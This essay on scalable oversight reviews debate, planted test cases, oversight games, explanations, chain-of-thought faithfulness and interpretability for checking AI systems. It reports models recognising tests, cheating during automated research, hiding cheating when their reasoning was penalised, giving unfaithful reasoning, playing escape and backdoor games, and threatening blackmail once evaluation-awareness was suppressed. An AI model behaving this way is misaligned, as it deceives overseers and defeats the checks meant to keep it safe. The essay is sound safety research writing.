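Splitting up a disagreement may be easier than splitting up a whole task. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which advisers who disagree work together to find the simpler, checkable points their disagreement depends on. The method improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

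Safety research has the novel's problem in a more serious form. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider how people might use AI systems to estimate whether the next, more capable system is safe. The estimate would combine many pieces of evidence, and people could make serious mistakes in combining them even if each piece were sound. Suppose a system passes five safety tests, each of which would wrongly pass a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous system would pass all five only once in 100,000 times. But suppose all five tests rely on the assumption that the system can't recognise a test. If there is a 5% chance that it can, and it would then pass all five, a dangerous system would pass them at least 5% of the time. That is at least 5,000 times as often, even though each test taken alone still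 wrongly passes a dangerous system only 10% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the problem would arise from honest mistakes, and they don't assume that the AI systems doing the research are trying to deceive anyone. They think training on human approval would skew these mistakes toward the ones people are least likely to notice. They argue that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

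### Planting cases with known answers

Examiners test detection dogs by hiding samples, and people can test a system that checks other work the same way. X-ray machines at many airports occasionally add a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener reports it. This measures how alert screeners are without anyone searching every bag.

People can also use planted cases to estimate how much a checker has missed, without reviewing all of the work themselves. Suppose engineers hide 50 faults in a very large program and ask an AI system to review it. The system finds 40 of them, or 80%, along with 120 real faults that the engineers confirm. If it finds real faults as easily as planted ones, those 120 are about 80% of the total, so there are about 150 real faults and it has missed about 30.

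The calculation fails if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. In one test in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), one model hid a backdoor in a short program, which still passed its usual tests but gave a wrong answer to an input the model had chosen. Another model then looked for the backdoor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that people would often have found these backdoors obvious, and that real attacks can involve several files. A model that finds 80% of such backdoors may find far fewer of those that a skilled attacker would write.

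Testing a checker with planted mistakes has a serious limit when the work is beyond human ability. People can plant only the mistakes they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that no human would make or recognise. A model may also behave differently if it can tell which cases people have planted. Still, a checker that misses most of the mistakes people understand is unlikely to catch many of the others, so planted cases are at least a good way to reject bad checkers.

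Researchers have tested debate and weak-to-strong training in much the same way, on questions where they knew the answer and the judge didn't. They needed the answers to tell whether the methods worked, so each method has a track record only on questions that somebody can answer. People who rely on debate for a question that nobody can answer are assuming that its record will hold there, just as they would assume this of a model's record if they relied on the model directly. The assumption may be safer for debate, but researchers still have to show that.

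### What happens as the gap grows

A checking method that works when the system is slightly better than its judge may fail when the system is much better. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with four games between language models, in which one player tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. Two of the games were debate and the backdoor game. In the third, Mafia, five villagers had to identify a secret killer among the players. In the fourth, a model playing a fictional AI system tried to escape from its company.

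They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to describe the gap between the players. A player whose rating is D points lower than the opponent's should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so someone 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, then worked out how its skill at each game changed with that rating.

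They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If there are three steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chances with the best number of steps were:

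| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

The chances fell further when the system was stronger. We shouldn't treat these figures as predictions about real systems, because models played every part, the escape was role-play, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, which may not match ability well. The games also differ in how often the overseer would win by luck. In debate, a judge who picks one of two answers at random will be right half the time, so debate's lead over the other games may be smaller than it looks.

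The differences between the games are more informative than the exact percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning against them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked rather than because they hid them better. So whether people can keep up with stronger systems seems to depend partly on which task they give the overseer.

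### Questioning the system as one would a person

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, propose a more familiar method in an article for Warwick Business School. People decide whom to believe without inspecting one another's neurons, and they think we could judge AI systems in much the same way. We could ask a system for its reasons, ask how its answer would change if an assumption changed, and point out when it contradicts its earlier answers. They propose doing this throughout the system's use as well as before its release.

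Chater and Myers accept that the reasons a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. But the same is often true of people. They think we trust people because people's explanations hold up when challenged, so whether each explanation is literally true matters less.

This method's main advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that contradictions alone can reveal an AI system's mistakes. One system in their tests recommended bail for a defendant only after they had added a felony to his criminal record. It is hard to say who should get bail, but a longer criminal record is clearly not a reason to grant it.

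Chater and Myers concede that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and might even be trying to deceive its questioner. Looking for contradictions can reveal that a system is wrong somewhere, but can't establish that it is right. For example, a system that always overestimated a bridge's strength by a fifth could answer any number of questions about it without contradicting itself.

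Experiments suggest that questioning an AI system helps in some circumstances. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant did much better than the assistant alone, and much better than they did without it. But when researchers make a single model argue for the wrong answer half the time, people who question it are less accurate than people who watch a debate, according to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Many of their mistakes came from the model hiding relevant evidence. Carro and colleagues also found no improvement when people questioned a single model. Questioning therefore seems to work better on a model that makes mistakes than on one that is arguing for a wrong answer, and a user may not know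 which kind she has.

### Two tests of AI research

AI systems did research in two studies from the summer of 2026, which differ mainly in how the human researchers judged the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten bad habits, such as flattery and deception. Standard tests for these habits already existed, so a computer could score every attempt. The AI researchers read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw the score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

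The score for each habit combined three to five tests. For each test, the evaluators calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one easy test. There was also a test that the AI researchers never saw, much like the blind test of a dog. The top method for each of the ten habits did better on it than the untrained model.

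Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven habits for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

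A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these 39, an AI researcher had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The true figure could be higher, because the model that confirmed each case was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Goel and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a model will overlook tricks that seem acceptable to a copy of itself.

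This study shows that people can judge AI research without following how the system produced it, if they have already decided how to measure success and can hide part of the measurement. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that the tests are only stand-ins for how a model will behave in use.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested an AI system, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the system's papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

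The AI systems did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they gave up on their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that his system had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

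Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons for choosing these reviewers. Ordinary peer review can be inconsistent; when the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The reviewers in this study were the original authors, who had spent months on the question and could quickly see where the work went wrong.

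This solution won't be available for research that no human has done. If an AI system worked on a question beyond its reviewers' abilities, they would have no work of their own to compare with it, and they could find it much harder to recognise a small failed experiment that the system presented as a discovery.

AI reviewers might help. Kirgis and colleagues had their systems ask another copy of the model to review each draft, and it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The systems mostly responded by adding caveats. The copy's verdicts were right, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers could test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad by mixing in a few good ones and seeing whether it accepts them.

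## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

People who can't judge an answer often ask for an explanation, hoping it will help them notice when the system is wrong. Experiments only partly support this hope. An explanation may report what produced an answer, convince people that the answer is right, or let them check it, but it may do one of these without doing the others.

### A highlighted spot on an X-ray

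Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.93 for cancer. Another program then produces a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the score. The map highlights a pale spot in the upper right lung.

The map is faithful if it correctly shows what produced the score. Engineers can test this by covering the spot and running the network again. If the score falls to 0.2, the spot mattered. If it falls only to 0.91, the network was mostly using something else, perhaps the lettering in the corner.

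The map is plausible if it convinces the doctor. She knows that tumours can look like pale spots, so the map may convince her whether or not the network used the spot. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools gave reassuring explanations even for untrained networks.

The map lets the doctor verify the answer if she can use it to tell whether the answer is right. If she looks at the spot and recognises a blood vessel seen end-on, she has caught an error. But if the spot could be either a tumour or an old scar, she cannot tell which from the map, even if the map is both faithful and plausible.

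### What the studies show on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made decisions such as whether a review was fake. People given AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. But in a comparison of 7,706 participants, they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given AI advice without explanations. If scores typically vary by ten percentage points, that is a gain of about one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. No type of explanation was significantly better than the others.

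A small gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people caught more errors. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones, so they get 68 + 10 = 78 questions right. With explanations, they trust it more, accepting 95% of its right answers and rejecting 30% of its wrong ones. They now get 76 + 6 = 82 questions right, but catch six errors instead of ten.

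In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned which answers were right.

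People and an AI system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when the people got explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both. The second figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and the true effect could be zero or negative. No study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

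Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who sees 30 explanations and then learns which answers were right may notice that the system tends to be wrong when it relies on a certain feature. Without feedback, she can judge only how convincing each explanation is. If this is the reason, explanations help most where somebody knows the right answers, and there people can measure how often the system is right even without explanations.

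### Doctors with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a faulty system. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that each clinician saw nine cases, two of them without AI as a baseline. In six others, they saw a model's predictions. Half of these predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was at least 80. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, in the form of heat maps of the X-rays.

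The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. With it, their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have helped slightly against the biased model, but the difference could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven.

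University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw bones highlighted when the question was about pneumonia had a reason to ignore the model, but apparently few did. Most did not know that AI models could have systematic biases, so training might have made the maps more useful. They were also answering a survey, and might have looked more carefully at an X-ray of their own patient. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that they did.

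Heat maps only approximate what a network does, which might explain this result. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested an exact explanation in experiments published in 2021, with 3,800 participants in all. Their model predicted the prices of New York flats by multiplying features such as the number of bathrooms by fixed weights and adding the results. Some participants saw the whole calculation, which was simple enough to follow, and others saw only the features and the predicted price.

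People who saw a calculation with only two features were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the flat was. An explanation that helps people understand how a system works may therefore make it harder for them to notice when it is wrong.

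Other medical studies give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured whether explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI advice made them more accurate, but adding heat maps did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

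### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suggest a reason the results vary. They think explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone only if the person can use them to verify the system's answer.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI system indicates only that there is a way through, the user has to accept the answer, ignore it or solve the maze herself. But if it also draws the path, she can see in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Similarly, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. Even a system less accurate than its user could help, because she could accept its valid paths and solve the other mazes herself.

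The explanation has to fit the question. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them does little to answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Highlighting the words that most influenced an answer helps people check only some answers. If a user asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia saying he was born in Ulm, she can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, that praise may be what the system used, and the reviewer may still go on to say that the film was terrible. The user would have to read the whole review to find out, which is what she wanted to avoid.

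An obviously bad explanation can be a useful warning, for example if a heat map for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. But Fok and Weld point out that the system's answer may still be right. The doctor therefore has to make the diagnosis herself and has saved no time.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they did so even without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were available. If they were more inclined to call an explanation verifiable because it had worked, the pattern would be partly circular. In a fairer test, a separate group would try to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the explanations,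 and researchers would use the group's success to predict which explanations would help in a new experiment.

The two experiments on errors fit the thesis fairly well. The weights in the price model show how it reached its figure, but not what a flat is worth. Likewise, a heat map that highlights part of a lung doesn't show whether pneumonia or heart failure caused the patient's symptoms.

Making an explanation easier to understand may not help either. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) added everyday analogies to technical explanations. For example, they compared certain glands in a biopsy, which are a sign of prostate cancer, to a horn, which is a sign of a unicorn. They asked 280 people without medical training to judge images for skin cancer with the help of an imperfect AI system. The analogies did not make people better at deciding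 when to rely on it. Participants' comments suggested that some had gone by how plausible an analogy seemed. Even a plausible analogy doesn't help a person check whether the glands are actually in the biopsy.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help in another way. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* describes cases where both the AI system and people working alone were wrong. When people saw the system's explanation for its wrong answer, their judgments shifted towards the right one. The explanation may have made them reread the report. Fok and Weld could count this as a kind of verification, but their thesis becomes hard to test if every explanation that prompts someone to think again counts.

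### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

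A user who saw only the written reasoning would not have known that the hint mattered. If the professor was wrong, the user would have read a plausible argument for a wrong answer, without the most important reason to doubt it.

The hints in this experiment were easy to follow, so the models could use them without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR tried hints that took several steps to decode, and the models almost always showed that they were using them. Written reasoning may therefore be a fairly good record only when a model needs the writing to solve the problem.

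Training can also make the record of a model's reasoning less reliable. In another study from 2025, OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a model that was learning to write code. The second model caught much more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning. But when OpenAI penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. This is the same problem as with the approving rater, except that training now rewards the reasoning, as well as the answer, for looking good.

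An unfaithful explanation can still let people verify an answer. Anthropic researchers found that a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which it had not used. Anyone can still use that method to confirm that 95 is right. People can likewise check a mathematical proof even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the result. But when nobody can check a model's advice, an unfaithful explanation doesn't help the user verify it, and may lead her to trust it more.

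### In defence of explanations after the fact

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, which only approximate a system's reasoning, against critics who they think have gone too far. Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the system completely would make the system unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, so an approximation can improve people's understanding too.

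This is right, but it matters where the approximation fails. Suppose an explanation tool matches a network's output for 95% of patients. If the other 5% are unusual patients, on whom the network also makes most of its mistakes, the explanation will be misleading in the cases where a doctor most needs it.

The best evidence that explanations help is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who saw heat maps explaining the system's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

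Jabbour and colleagues also gave clinicians heat maps of chest X-rays, so the results may differ because the studies asked different questions. A radiologist can often tell whether there is a lesion by looking at the highlighted spot, but the cause of a patient's respiratory failure isn't a spot on the image. If this is the reason, Senoner's result supports both the defence and Fok and Weld's thesis. But the clinicians' training and the models' faults also differed, so we would need an experiment that varied only the question to be sure.

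Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard, much as Zerilli and colleagues do, because human experts' explanations can be unfaithful too. But if post hoc explanations are meant to help catch errors, comparing them with human ones doesn't show whether they work.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can make people too trusting, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. Developers could make doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, or wait thirty seconds for its advice. They could also tell doctors how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and which unusual cases it handles badly. These proposals are sensible, though the last would better describe the system's track record to doctors, which premise 2 already recommends.

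### When an honest explanation fails

All this assumes a good explanation is available. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that sometimes it won't be, even if the explainer is honest, wants to help and shares some knowledge with the listener. The explainer has to find a concept the listener already understands and connect the new idea to it. A doctor might understand an algorithm that combines many simple models if an engineer compared it to getting second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

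In their model, the explainer knows N concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener knows K of the others. The explainer doesn't know which K, so it tries them one at a time. On average it needs

N / (K + 1)

attempts to find one that works. With 300 concepts and ten in common, that is about 27 attempts. Suppose a successful explanation is worth £100 to the two of them and each attempt costs £5 of their time. They would expect to spend about £136, so the reasonable choice is not to begin, although ten good starting points exist. If the explainer knew 3,000 concepts and the listener still shared only ten, it would need about 273 attempts. An AI system that knows much more than its users may therefore find it harder to explain itself to them.

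The model probably exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because good explainers don't choose starting points at random. A teacher knows roughly what a twelve-year-old has learned, and a language model has read many explanations written for beginners. But the model understates the difficulty in another way, because its listener accepts any chain of connections, however long. It also assumes the explainer is honest, which a user can't take for granted in a system that has learned to win approval.

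Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems without an explanation, and that developers should earn this trust through independent checks and track records in particular fields. They compare this to relying on calculators, which comes close to premise 2. They also worry that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these now may ask for fewer genuine ones later.

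## Whether a model's inner workings must be understood before it is deployed

Even when users can't follow an explanation, developers can study a system before they release it. Some people think they should be required to, at least for systems that are very capable or used for high-stakes decisions.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. She argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests, and that people can find faults more easily in a model they can read. She adds that explanations of an unreadable model are no substitute, because they only approximate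 what it does.

Her main example is COMPAS, the proprietary program for predicting reoffending mentioned earlier, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for an accurate short list of rules, and found this one:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
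- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. The list is less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Anyone can also see what the list leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is.

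Rudin's proposal would leave Hinton's AI surgeon legal unless an interpretable one could also cure 90% of patients, so nobody would have to give up accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, states the proposal more strictly, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model with similar accuracy exists. Proving that nobody could build such a model is very hard, and according to the paper, the rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions, so it might well ban the surgeon. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems the most practical of the three, because it would show how much accuracy the black box adds without requiring that proof.

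Whether interpretable models are less accurate depends on the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and she gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the records. She concedes that deep learning has large advantages with images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those systems too. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

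Readable models can also be harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the list above predicts that a 40-year-old man with five earlier offences will be arrested. A reader who follows it from the top might think his age is part of the reason, because the third rule applies only to people who don't match the first two. But the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three offences, so his age made no difference. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations people find by inspection can contain any number of such unnecessary conditions, and recommends computing the explanation instead. A program can do this exactly and quickly for rule lists, so the problem doesn't remove their advantage over networks.

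None of this contradicts premise 2 of the dog argument. If chemists could build an instrument as good as a detection dog and explain every step it took, most people would prefer the instrument, but they would not have been wrong to rely on the dog before. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sensibly argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system works on new patients, or harder for doctors and the system to make good decisions together.

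### Amodei's argument about powerful systems

Nobody has a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, so Rudin's proposal offers little help with language models. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, makes a separate argument about them. He runs Anthropic, which sells such models. In steps, he argues:

1. Developers train language models instead of designing them, so they can't work out from the design what a model will do.
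2. Training might therefore produce a model that deceives people or seeks power.
3. Behavioural tests are an unreliable way to find deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists.
4. Models may soon be central to the economy and act with great autonomy.
5. It would then be "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.

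Amodei says he is "very concerned" about deploying such models without better interpretability, but he does not demand that companies wait until they can inspect them. He opposes a legal requirement for now because the methods are so new that it isn't clear what a law should ask for. He would prefer a law that makes companies disclose how they test their models, including any use of interpretability. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. He also thought extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the inspection methods might come too late.

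The argument depends most on its third step. If testers could find deceit by watching what a model does, they would have much less need to look inside it. The evidence that some models can recognise a test gives Amodei some support here, even for models with no tendency to deceive.

### Whether it is enough to run the system

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified belief or freedom from discrimination, which they may be able to get another way. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its system treats women differently could resubmit thousands of applications with only the applicant's sex changed.

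Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the argument more formal by describing four levels of access to a system. At the first, people don't know the system exists. At the second, they know about it and may see some examples of its output. At the third, they can run it whenever they like, and at the fourth, they can also see how it works. For Shen, trusting a system to do a job means predicting that it will do the job. Anyone who can run the system on any data can gather evidence for that prediction, so they don't need to see how it works.

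Shen argues that understanding a model's inner workings usually isn't sufficient either, because people can't tell what a complex program will do just by reading it. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Doctors likewise insist on trials for drugs that ought to work in theory, and the results for the heart drugs in CAST make it hard to disagree with them.

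The claim that running the system is enough is less convincing. Shen defines the job as something a computer can score from the system's behaviour, but a safety plan that nobody can judge has no such score. Running the system more times only produces more answers that nobody can mark. A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, because testers may not have inputs that it would treat as real use.

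Shen also accepts that looking inside a model can reveal faults with little or no data. If a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture, we can predict that it will miss sauce without a spoon. He thinks that finding good reasoning inside a model is much weaker evidence, and this seems right, because the rest of the model may still have faults.

### What researchers do inside a model

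At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers have several ways to find out what these numbers mean.

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect activations from requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, then find weights that separate the two groups:

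score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If new harmful requests also get high scores, the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda describes using probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. The model often complied, but a probe could still detect from its activations that the request was harmful. Probes also take little enough computation to run every time somebody uses a model.

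Wiblin had seen a success rate of 99.9% for this experiment. Nanda warned that people would be too impressed, because nobody had yet had much chance to try to fool the probes. A probe also needs labelled examples. To build one for lying, researchers would need cases where they knew the model had lied rather than made a mistake, and they often can't tell which it was.

Researchers use feature dictionaries to look for concepts they have not chosen in advance. Single activations are hard to interpret because models mix many concepts together. Suppose a layer has two activations. Concept A adds 1 to both, while concept B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first activation rises for either concept, so we can't use it alone to distinguish them. But half the sum of the two activations measures A, and half their difference measures B. Real models have far more concepts than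 activations in a layer, so nobody can separate them this neatly. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, or internal patterns that represent concepts, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that they had found something the model uses. But the list of features is incomplete, so failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks that concept.

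To find out what causes a model's answer, researchers change part of the computation while it runs. For example, they can ask the model which sport Babe Ruth played, and replace the activations in one part of the model with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part helps to supply the fact. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person or a dog, because they can't rerun a brain in exactly the same state with one thing changed.

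Researchers can change a model's behavior as they intended and still be wrong about what they changed inside it. In an experiment Nanda describes, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave train directions there for visiting the tower. Later work found that if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may likewise only suppress it, leaving it easier to recover than if it had been erased.

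### Reading words that a model has not written

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Methods that don't depend on what a model writes down are therefore becoming more important.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the numbers in the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table, J. Leaving out a rescaling step,

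word scores = W × (J × activations)

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into words. High scores go to words that such activations tend to make the model more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never produces them in this case.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. This shows that later steps in the model's reasoning use these patterns.

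The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers removed them, the model still spoke fluently and answered simple questions, but it could do hardly any multi-step reasoning. When they changed "Spanish" to "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. A fault in something the model does automatically might therefore never appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to express.

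Looking inside a model has still produced evidence that a record of its behaviour could not. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail. But the lens used to read its internal activity showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything, and when researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. This isn't proof, since suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways. But it is a reason to doubt the model's perfect score, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed it.

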